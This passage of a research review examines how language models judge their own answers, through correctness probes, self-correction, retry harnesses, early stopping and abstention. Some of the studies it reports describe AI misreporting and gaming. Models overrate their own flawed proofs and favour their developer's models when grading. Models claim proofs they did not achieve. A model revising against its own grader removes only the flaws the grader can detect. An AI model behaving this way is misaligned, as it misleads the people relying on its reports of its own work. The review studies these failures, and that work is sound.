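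The study's most useful finding is about which errors the probe missed. The researchers restarted each wrong trace from many points along it, usually eight or sixteen times from each, and counted how often the model then reached the right answer. On some problems, the model had almost no chance from the start. In other traces, another attempt could well have succeeded even from the end. In a third group, the model had been doing well enough until a single step spoiled the trace.

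With the larger model, the probe gave 81% of the spoiled traces at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the traces that were still recoverable. It missed the hopeless traces about as often as the spoiled ones. A sign error halfway through a calculation could easily have this effect, because the later steps may follow correctly from the wrong number, which makes the working look more settled than a trace that is still switching between answers.

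A probe trained differently on the same activations gave the spoiled traces lower scores than the recoverable ones. The activations evidently contained the information needed to distinguish them, but the usual training on final answers had not taught probes to detect it. Still, no single probe found the spoiling step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone.

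### Confidence that grows either way

A model's confidence in its upcoming answer has a similar fault. Welch and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, this confidence grew at about the same rate before right and wrong answers, so its growth doesn't help tell them apart.

Welch and colleagues' explanation was that the reasoning itself makes the answer predictable. They tested this by blanking out every mention of the answer in the trace and recalculating the answer's probability. They scored the result with a ranking measure that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

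On questions about everyday pictures, blanking the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without any reasoning. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. On visual maths, blanking the answer raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. Repeating the answer may be most of the problem on questions about everyday pictures, but reasoning can point to a conclusion without stating it.

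Other measures of confidence performed better. The table compares three of them on the full set of visual maths problems, using the same ranking measure. The last column shows results for a version of the model that its developers had trained to reason.

| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
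| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 80% in the version trained to reason, but the answers' probabilities became almost useless for telling which answers were right. Agreement among separate attempts became more useful, probably because separate attempts can make different mistakes, whereas an answer's probability comes from a single line of reasoning.

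Hedne and colleagues explain rising warmth before human errors as people talking themselves into their answers, and Welch and colleagues propose something similar for models. But in Metcalfe's data, warmth rose differently before right and wrong answers, whereas the model's confidence rose the same way before both, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong.

The probability also isn't a rating like Metcalfe's, since the model reported nothing while it reasoned. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether its answer was right, they found that reasoning had not generally inflated its confidence. The rise in probability is better evidence of how text constrains the next word than of anything like a feeling.

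### When two errors cancel

So far a right answer has counted as a success, however the model reached it. Suppose a model has to work out 5 − (3 − 7) and writes "3 − 7 is 4. 5 + 4 is 9." The answer, 9, is correct, but the model lost the minus sign in 3 − 7 = −4 and then added where it should have subtracted. Either mistake alone would have given 1, but together they cancel. The same working would also give 9 for 5 − (7 − 3), where the right answer is 1.

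A researcher who trains a probe on final answers labels this attempt "right", the same as a sound solution. If the probe gave the lucky attempt a low score, training would treat that as an error and push the score up.

Testing on final answers has the same effect. Suppose that of ten attempts, six are sound, two are lucky and two are wrong. One score gives 0.9 to all eight right answers and 0.1 to the wrong ones. Another gives 0.9 only to the sound attempts and 0.1 to the rest, so it perfectly separates sound reasoning from unsound.

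| Score | AUROC for right answers | AUROC for sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High for every right answer | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| High only for sound attempts | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The better judge of reasoning scores worse on the usual test. Checking whether repeated attempts agree doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that remembers an answer from training can give it every time, whatever working it writes.

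Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how a small Qwen3 model reached right answers by unsound reasoning on competition maths. The most common flaw was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. A careful solver could often fill that gap. Other flaws could not be repaired, as when a solver reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

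In what the researchers call miracle steps, the model's reasoning broke down, but it then gave the right answer without deriving it. To see where the answer might have come from, they made the model answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was on this list for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers. A list of 64 gives the model many chances to include the right answer, but most of the problems had far more than 64 possible answers.

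Mang and colleagues then gave stronger models 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both models are now old, and the rates on ordinary questions should be lower because the researchers chose these 32 to catch flawed reasoning.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds a smaller gap between right answers and right reasoning in the best and largest models, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. The paper contrasts this with an earlier analysis of olympiad problems, in which only 14.3% of o3-mini's right final answers, and none of DeepSeek-R1's, came with a fully correct solution.

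### Models as judges of proofs

Grading the whole argument would catch lucky guesses if the grader could see the flaws. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Proof or Bluff?*, using the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Former olympiad contestants graded the models' proofs, and so did three of the models, which were given a correct solution and a marking scheme. The table gives average total scores out of 42 for those three models' own proofs.

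| Author of the proofs | Experts' grade | Its own grade | Grades from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 2.0 (o4-mini), 19.0 (o3-mini) |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 11.1 (o4-mini), 17.1 (Claude 3.7) |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 (o3-mini), 23.3 (Claude 3.7) |

Claude 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini all badly overrated their own proofs, mostly because they missed errors, whoever had made them. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini overrated nearly every model's proofs, and o4-mini graded its own proofs lower than the other two graded them. o4-mini also favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its developer, giving them 41% more points after allowing for the experts' grades.

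Later models are better graders. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad-level proofs that experts had already graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, they depended heavily on the instructions, and a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs.

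Two of the graders' mistakes are relevant to lucky guesses. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed argument and approved it. In other cases it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself, and passed the proof as complete. A grader that can solve the problem is especially prone to the second mistake, because it can fill in the missing step. Under one of the prompts that helped, the model had to repair the proof first, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

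In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by planting subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts graded the 48 proofs from 0 to 7 and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the 20 models tested agreed with them that well. Since people planted these errors, the result may not apply to the mistakes that models make themselves.

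Much higher figures for automatic grading usually describe averages. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models' average grades from an automatic grader and from experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. That makes the grader good for comparing models. But errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average, as the two sign errors did, and the paper still recommends that people check individual grades.

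Grading is riskier when the same model revises its proof to pass its own grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes such runs ending in a deeply flawed proof that the grader accepts almost completely. Each revision removes something the grader flagged, so the errors that remain are the ones it can't detect.

### Saying when an answer is a guess

A model can also help its reader by not claiming more than it has shown. Petrov and colleagues found in 2025 that models almost always claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually knew when they hadn't. The best current models behave very differently. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements from research papers that later work has shown to be false. A response scores 3 points for saying the statement is false, 2 for admitting failure, 1 for proving a different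 statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved the original. The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

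A program that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, so the last three models would have scored higher by saying "I can't prove this" every time. In August, GPT-6 Astra never falsely claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91. On a separate set of research questions, it got 13 final answers wrong and presented them all as guesses. GPT-6.1 Sol also never falsely claimed a proof in August, and it presented all its wrong answers as guesses.

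This is a large change in 18 months, and it matters to anyone deciding which proofs to check. But every statement in the first test is false, so the test can't show whether a model also doubts true statements. Similarly, the label "guess" is useful only if the model rarely applies it to right answers, since a model that called everything a guess would also have marked all 13 errors.

Another limit of the research questions is that the grader compares only final answers, so a lucky one would pass. Dekoninck and colleagues also asked models to prove 53 theorems in Lean, which rules out lucky guesses. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, proving 47.2% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although it answered over 90% of the other questions correctly. The gap between its two scores doesn't measure luck, because the problems differ and writing a proof in Lean is a separate skill.

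### Whether a model has an advantage over outsiders

A model's judgement of its own work may be useful even if an outsider could have made the same judgement. Researchers use "privileged access" to mean information about a model's state that only the model can use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for such access by giving another model the same text and seeing whether that model judges the work equally well. Metcalfe's students would have failed a similar test on insight problems, because average difficulty predicted their success better than their own predictions did.

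Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on questions from the MMLU exam. When the models could see the answers, Qwen made better predictions about both, probably because it knew more of the answers itself. When they saw only the questions, they predicted Llama's success about equally well, with 77.6% accuracy for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen.

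That tie shows no advantage for self-prediction, but the test was unlikely to reveal one. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either predictor.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models at once. It ranked those models' right answers above their wrong ones better than copies of Qwen3-8B that had each trained on one model's record, so learning how other models did on similar questions helped more than focusing on a single model. The AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma3-27B.

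Studies disagree on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their success. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used a record of their past behaviour to predict how they would behave on new questions. Their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19, while an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, and neither was better at predicting itself.

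By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer helps other models predict what the first model will do next. The model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. Some of this advantage could come from the model having seen its own reasoning trace, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write such traces, showed it too.

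A model could have a real advantage in predicting itself without looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a finding that the more similar two models are, the better they predict each other. Each model is most similar to itself, so it could predict itself well just by working out what it would do. Similarly, people might predict that a sibling will hate a film because they would hate it themselves.

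The clearest evidence that models do have private information about their success comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026). They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations as it read the question, and others used a different model's activations for the same question. Over all the questions, the probes that used another model's activations generally did about as well as the one that used the model's own.

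But the models usually succeeded and failed together, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Gemma and Llama nearly always get the same questions right, signs that Gemma will succeed also predict Llama's success, and any private information in Llama is hard to detect. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in every comparison, by about 5%. On maths, they still gave no advantage.

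This test is hard for the outsider because any sign that Gemma will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. The 5% advantage therefore shows that private information exists, but that information would help less on ordinary questions. The test's difficulty also makes the lack of an advantage in maths more striking.

The split between factual questions and maths problems resembles Metcalfe's 1986 contrast between trivia and insight problems, although she did not compare people's judgements with those of outsiders. Whether a model has stored the name of a river depends on its own training, and its activations can show whether it has. A maths problem tends to be hard for the same reasons no matter who attempts it, so another model that reads the problem can judge its difficulty just as well.

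## Self-critique, retrying and knowing when to stop

Being able to partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones helps a model only if something acts on that information. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this division to agents. An agent assesses how its work is going, then uses that assessment to decide whether to check a result, change strategy, ask for help or stop. A model that checks its own work in a loop therefore needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones and a rule for acting on it.

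Even when scores rank attempts perfectly, a poor rule for using them can select the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues, who studied scores based on token probabilities, imagine five attempts at one question. Four give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth gives the right answer and scores 2. Taking the highest-scoring attempt selects the right answer, but adding up the scores for each answer selects the wrong one, by four to two.

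### When a second attempt pays

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out how good a signal has to be before retrying helps. Let R be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that a retry makes right, and D the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a fraction p of the flagged answers are wrong, the average gain from retrying a flagged answer is

pR − (1 − p)D

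This is positive only if

p > D / (R + D)

This fits d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results from prompting a small model to reconsider its answers. On maths, the model corrected wrong answers at the same rate as it changed right ones to wrong, so retrying raised accuracy because more than half of the first answers were wrong. On crosswords, it corrected 7% of wrong answers and changed 62% of right ones to wrong, so retrying would help only if more than about 90% of the first answers were wrong. Just over 90% were, so accuracy barely changed.

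Hegde tested an old and weak model, LLaMA-2-7B, on school arithmetic. A detector that checked the model's working flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of those were wrong. But retrying fixed only 12.3% of wrong answers, and none of the retry policies raised accuracy significantly. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have added only about 66 correct answers, or five percentage points.

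*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) finds that missed errors limit accuracy more than failed repairs do. In a task on molecular formulas, 22% of the claims were wrong at first. The checker caught 82% of these errors and 97% of the repairs worked, which leaves an error rate of 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. Most of the remaining errors were ones the checker had missed.

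### Self-correction since 2023

Early reports that models could improve their reasoning by criticising it often depended on outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that some earlier experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. That reduces the damage rate to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. When Huang and colleagues removed the key, accuracy mostly fell. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

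| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also showed that self-critique should be compared with methods that use the same number of responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, three copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0% after nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

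*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that models struggled to find errors but could correct them when told where they were. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors, but a count of corrected errors doesn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

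Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted both the wrong answers that self-correction repaired and the right answers it damaged. Solving a SAT problem means finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, which may be hard to find but are easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

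| Model | SAT: repaired | SAT: damaged | HLE: repaired | HLE: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Self-correction clearly works on SAT, where a model can check its answer against the formula. The gains on HLE are poor evidence of self-correction. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy still rose by 2.5 to 7 points because they had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 11%, a score that might improve even if the model changed its answers at random.

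More structured checking can raise the repair rate. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), guided checking repaired 38.7% of 393 wrong answers, compared with 17.3% for Self-Refine, a widely used method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. *BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward checks of maths solutions, repaired 261 wrong answers and made 22 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. But repeating unreliable checks makes answers worse. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), five rounds of ordinary self-checking on questions about medical images lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%.

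### Retrying on a model's own scores

Cao and colleagues argue that models already produce a useful confidence signal and lack only a rule for acting on it. Across nine models, higher confidence scores generally went with more right answers, but low scores did not consistently lead to longer reasoning. Claude models often wrote less when their scores were high, while several open models wrote more.

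The researchers therefore built a "harness", a program that controls an unchanged model. The model gives its feeling-of-knowing score, tries to solve the problem, then gives a confidence score with a short reason. A rule combines the two scores to determine whether to accept the answer or try again, with up to four attempts in total. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons but not its earlier working, because the working might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate judge reads the working from each and picks an answer without seeing the scores.

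They fitted the rule separately for each model, using 100 problems not used in the later tests. The rule is a support vector machine, which plots each answer by its two scores and draws a boundary between right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for four of the models, followed by calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after | AUROC combined | Calibration error after | Calibration error combined |
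|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.834 | 52.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.835 | 40.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 51.8 | 4.4 |

The AUROC of 0.745 is thus for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Sonnet 4.6 got 58 of the 100 problems right, so the figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The combined figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of 134 versions of the rule for each model on the same 100 problems.

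GPT-OSS ranked its answers better, but only Sonnet 4.6 met all the researchers' standards for both ranking and calibration. They tested the full harness only on Sonnet 4.6, with 1,859 questions. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on 668 questions from a checked version of HLE, from 74.3% to 84.3% on 388 programming problems, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on 803 problems with images.

The next table compares the harness with other ways of using extra computation on all 1,859 questions. Budget forcing adds a word such as "Wait" when the model tries to finish. Two other methods make four attempts at each question. In one, a scoring model picks the best attempt, and in the other, a language model reads all four and gives a final answer.

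| Method | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, scoring model | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

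The harness was the most accurate and cost just over half as much as always making four attempts. Self-Refine cost less per point gained, adding about 4 points for an extra 16 cents, while the harness added 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the scores. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the harness got 47.0% right, compared with 45.7% for retrying at random with the same average number of attempts and 44.0% for a single attempt. The harness's result has a margin of ten points either way, so the test can't show that the scores made retrying more accurate. The scores did help in deciding when to stop. When the harness accepted the first attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the decision was random.

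### Which problem, but not which attempt

The harness helped most on problems where the model's first confidence score was low, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 55% in the middle group but fell from 67% to 64% in the high-confidence group. A system can therefore use the scores to choose which problems to retry.

The confidence scores don't show which attempt at a problem is best. In the smaller test, choosing the highest-scoring of four attempts gave the right answer 44% of the time, the same as a single attempt, although at least one of the four was right for 53% of the problems. The scores also varied little between attempts at the same problem, with a typical standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. This is weaker evidence, because scores of 0.81 for right attempts and 0.80 for wrong ones would still rank them perfectly.

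This is why the harness hides the scores from the judge. In one example, the question was which present-day Vietnamese province contains the site of the Ming general Mu Sheng's first major defeat. Sonnet 4.6 gave a score of 0.30 before solving and 0.18 after its first attempt, and it named a different province in each of four attempts. A vote would have been a four-way tie, but the judge read the working and correctly chose Nam Dinh.

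Other work mostly agrees. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe ranked attempts at the same question better than chance, but less well than it ranked answers across all questions. Counting how often each answer came up worked about as well. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) found that a difference in confidence between two answers to the same question is more reliable when it is large. Most of the differences in Sonnet 4.6's scores were tiny, so they probably mean little. However, *Confidence Comes from Experience* found that stated confidence separated right attempts from wrong ones quite well among equally hard questions.

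Zhou and colleagues used token probabilities from the start of a response, which mostly reflect the problem's difficulty, to decide how many attempts to make. They then used probabilities from the end of each response to weight its vote. This method scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote among 256 attempts, and used 82% fewer tokens.

### Comparing progress with uncertainty

The harness is applied only after the model has finished an answer. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *UPAIR*, try to intervene while the model is still working. They start from the observation that a person who has stopped having new thoughts but is still unsure of the answer is probably stuck.

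UPAIR measures progress by how much the model's activations change from one step of the trace to the next. To measure uncertainty, it has a much smaller model read the trace so far and assign probabilities to the possible answers. It combines the two signals because neither is enough alone. Activations change little both when a model has finished and when it is stuck, and uncertainty can be low even when the answer is wrong.

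| | Activations still changing | Activations settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain** | Healthy: carry on | Stagnant: change strategy |
| **Fairly sure** | No diagnosis: carry on | Ready: stop |

Before stopping, UPAIR also requires that the model has closed its reasoning and that the small model's preferred answer has stayed the same. It changes strategy by adjusting the probability of words that signal reflection.

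Across three models and five sets of problems, UPAIR labelled as stagnant 64.3% of the traces that would have ended in a wrong answer and 5.4% of those that would have ended in a correct one. Of the traces it labelled stagnant, 80.3% would have ended in a wrong answer. By Hegde's formula, intervening on the traces labelled stagnant would improve accuracy unless the damage rate is more than four times the repair rate.

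However, a later section of *UPAIR* reports very different stagnation rates for the same small model, 82.1% of wrong traces and 32.9% of right ones, without explaining the change. At those rates, fewer than half of the stagnant traces would have been heading for a wrong answer, so changing strategy would help overall only if it corrected wrong traces more reliably than it spoiled right ones.

UPAIR had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, beating the unaided model by 1 to 17 points. The largest gain was for QwQ-32B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the unaided model solved 15. UPAIR corrected five wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, while applying the same adjustment to every trace on a fixed schedule corrected two and made five wrong. This suggests that the timing matters, but so few changed answers could be due to chance.

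### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

A rule that stops a model early can accept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, but a rule that waits can let the model replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a researcher makes a model answer 100 problems halfway through its reasoning, and 60 answers are right. If the model carries on, it fixes 15 of the 40 wrong answers and loses 2 of the 60 right ones, ending with 73. Stopping every trace halfway would therefore mean 13 fewer right answers. A perfect rule would stop early on the 2 problems that the model would lose but not on the 15 it would fix, and so reach 75. In this example, stopping early can save a lot of work but can add at most 2 right answers.

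Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, express the choice as a comparison:

gain from stopping = P(current answer is right) − P(final answer will be right)

A forecast of the final result isn't enough to make this comparison. Two traces may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, so a probe trained to predict final success would give them the same score. But the current answer may have a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and 25% in the second. Stopping now would then raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second.

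One experiment measured how much accuracy a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, loses by working past a right answer. The model continued four times from each of 379 points at which it already had the right answer to a maths problem. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer, so the losses came from a few problems.

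Stopping too soon was the bigger danger. Among traces still running after 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose 8.5 points by 4,096 tokens in the small model and 20 points in a version with 7 billion parameters. A simple plot of accuracy against length doesn't show this improvement. If three of four traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

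When a model stops can greatly affect whether its answer is right. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming an earlier mistake and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false correction.

Stopping early at the best moment, as chosen with an answer key, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for the larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the practical rules the researchers tried both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

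Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues seem to find more room for improvement in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). On maths and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning and 89.4% when the researchers used the answer key to choose among twelve reasoning lengths. But with twelve chances to match the key, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, which a stopping rule without the key could not recognise. None of the ten stopping methods they tested on five models was consistently best. One kept the 82.4% score but saved little computation, while two that saved more scored 77.3%.

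Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often later answers were wrong after an earlier one was right. The rate ranged from 0.8% for gpt-oss-20b on competition maths to 20.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a test with two possible answers to each question. Some of the right answers on HaluEval were probably lucky guesses, so the model did not always abandon a sound answer when it changed to a wrong one.

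Most of the work a model does after reaching an answer neither helps nor harms. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this "verbose" overthinking, as opposed to the "harmful" kind that overturns a right answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on maths and found that over 90% of the reflections after a first answer only confirmed it. These reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a good stopping rule would do the opposite.

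Whether those few points are worth the tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate for early stops. It also stops when the model seems unlikely to solve the problem within its budget, whereas a rule that stops only at a confident answer would use the whole budget on a hopeless problem.

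## Abstention and human oversight

A stopping rule can end a hopeless attempt, but the model must then either give its best guess or say that it doesn't know. Which is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and silence earns nothing. A solver whose chance of being right is p can expect to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This beats silence only if

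p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the solver should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the solver should always guess.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. An overconfident agent that reports 90% confidence but is right half the time will answer anyway and lose an average of one point per question.

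### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a passable answer containing made-up facts.

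Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It will get 60 right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40.

| What the model does with the other 40 | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if mistakes cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 36 |
| Says "I don't know" | 60 | 60 |

A developer who compares models by the first score will prefer the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the abstention rule solved for k. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises. This would test the model's calibration without asking it for a probability.

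The argument shows that developers have little reason to discourage guessing, but not how much of the guessing the tests cause. A model could also guess because it learned from text in which people seldom wrote "I don't know".

### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models decline to give a definite answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the maths questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. A small language model scored the responses, and its verdicts were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

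Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and they also abstained less in maths and science, the main subjects of their extra training. Their reasoning traces sometimes expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

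Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards right answers, reduced abstention. This is better evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than comparing unrelated models, since the copies differ only in their training. But the models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old.

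*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) uses 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions to test whether models abstain when an instruction refers to an object that isn't there or could mean more than one object. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the GPT 5.4 family, model size made little difference to the rate, and more reasoning effort lowered it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but don't say when it can't. The models may therefore be detecting unsolvable problems without acting on that information, which psychologists would call a failure of control rather than monitoring.

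These tests mostly use questions that nobody could answer as asked. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that *AbstentionBench* has no separate category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. Whether an answer exists is separate from whether the model can find it, just as sensing that three words share an associate differs from knowing whether you will find it. By the standards of *AbstentionBench*, a model that declines a solvable olympiad problem has failed to abstain correctly, but declining was the right choice if its chance of success was 5% and a wrong answer would have had serious consequences.

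### Training for honest confidence

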